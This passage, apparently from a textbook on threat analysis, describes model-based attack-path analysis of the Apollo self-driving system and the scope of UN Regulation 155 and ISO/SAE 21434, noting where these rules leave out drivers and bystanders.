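Software can also check that every serious harm can be traced back to an entry point. In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), Dantas, Barner and colleagues did this for Apollo, an open-source self-driving system with more than 500,000 lines of code. They began with a safety analysis that identified four hazards and 21 ways they could arise. In one, the planning software sends the controls a wrong trajectory and the car brakes too little to avoid a collision. Their program then searched a model of the car's software and hardware for every route an attacker could use to cause such a failure. It found 246, including some that nobody had reported.

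The search is only as complete as the safety analysis and the model, which the researchers built by reading the code. If the safety engineers overlooked a hazard, the program won't look for attacks that cause it. Dantas and colleagues also note that this method can't identify threats to confidentiality, because leaking information doesn't by itself cause a crash.

Vehicle makers now have to produce threat analyses. UN Regulation 155, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, makes approval of a new type of vehicle depend on how its maker manages cybersecurity. The maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that covers development, production and the time vehicles spend on the road. The maker must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers, and test its defences. It must then keep monitoring for attacks and report to the authorities at least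 once a year.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard published in 2021, describes how to do cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Makers identify assets, the damage that could result if those assets were compromised, and the attack paths that could lead to it. They then rate the impact and feasibility of each attack and decide how to treat the risk. The standard also requires makers to keep monitoring for weaknesses and to agree with suppliers on who does what. The standard can be amended, so makers have to check the current version.

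These rules cover the system layer thoroughly and much of the operations layer, including back-end servers, communications and updates. They cover users less thoroughly. The regulation's list of threats includes people who unwittingly help an attacker, but both texts are about cyberattacks, so they largely leave out drivers who rely too much on a system that nobody has attacked. An analysis based on these rules would not have included the BlueCruise crashes.

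The wider world gets the least attention. ISO/SAE 21434 covers harm to road users, including pedestrians, and this harm can be financial loss or loss of privacy as well as injury. But it doesn't cover someone whose garden is filmed by a passing car, because that person isn't using the road. Neither text covers residents who want to refuse the technology. The drone company doesn't have to follow either text, and if its director borrowed their procedures, the team would still have to find most of the threats in the two outer rings itself.
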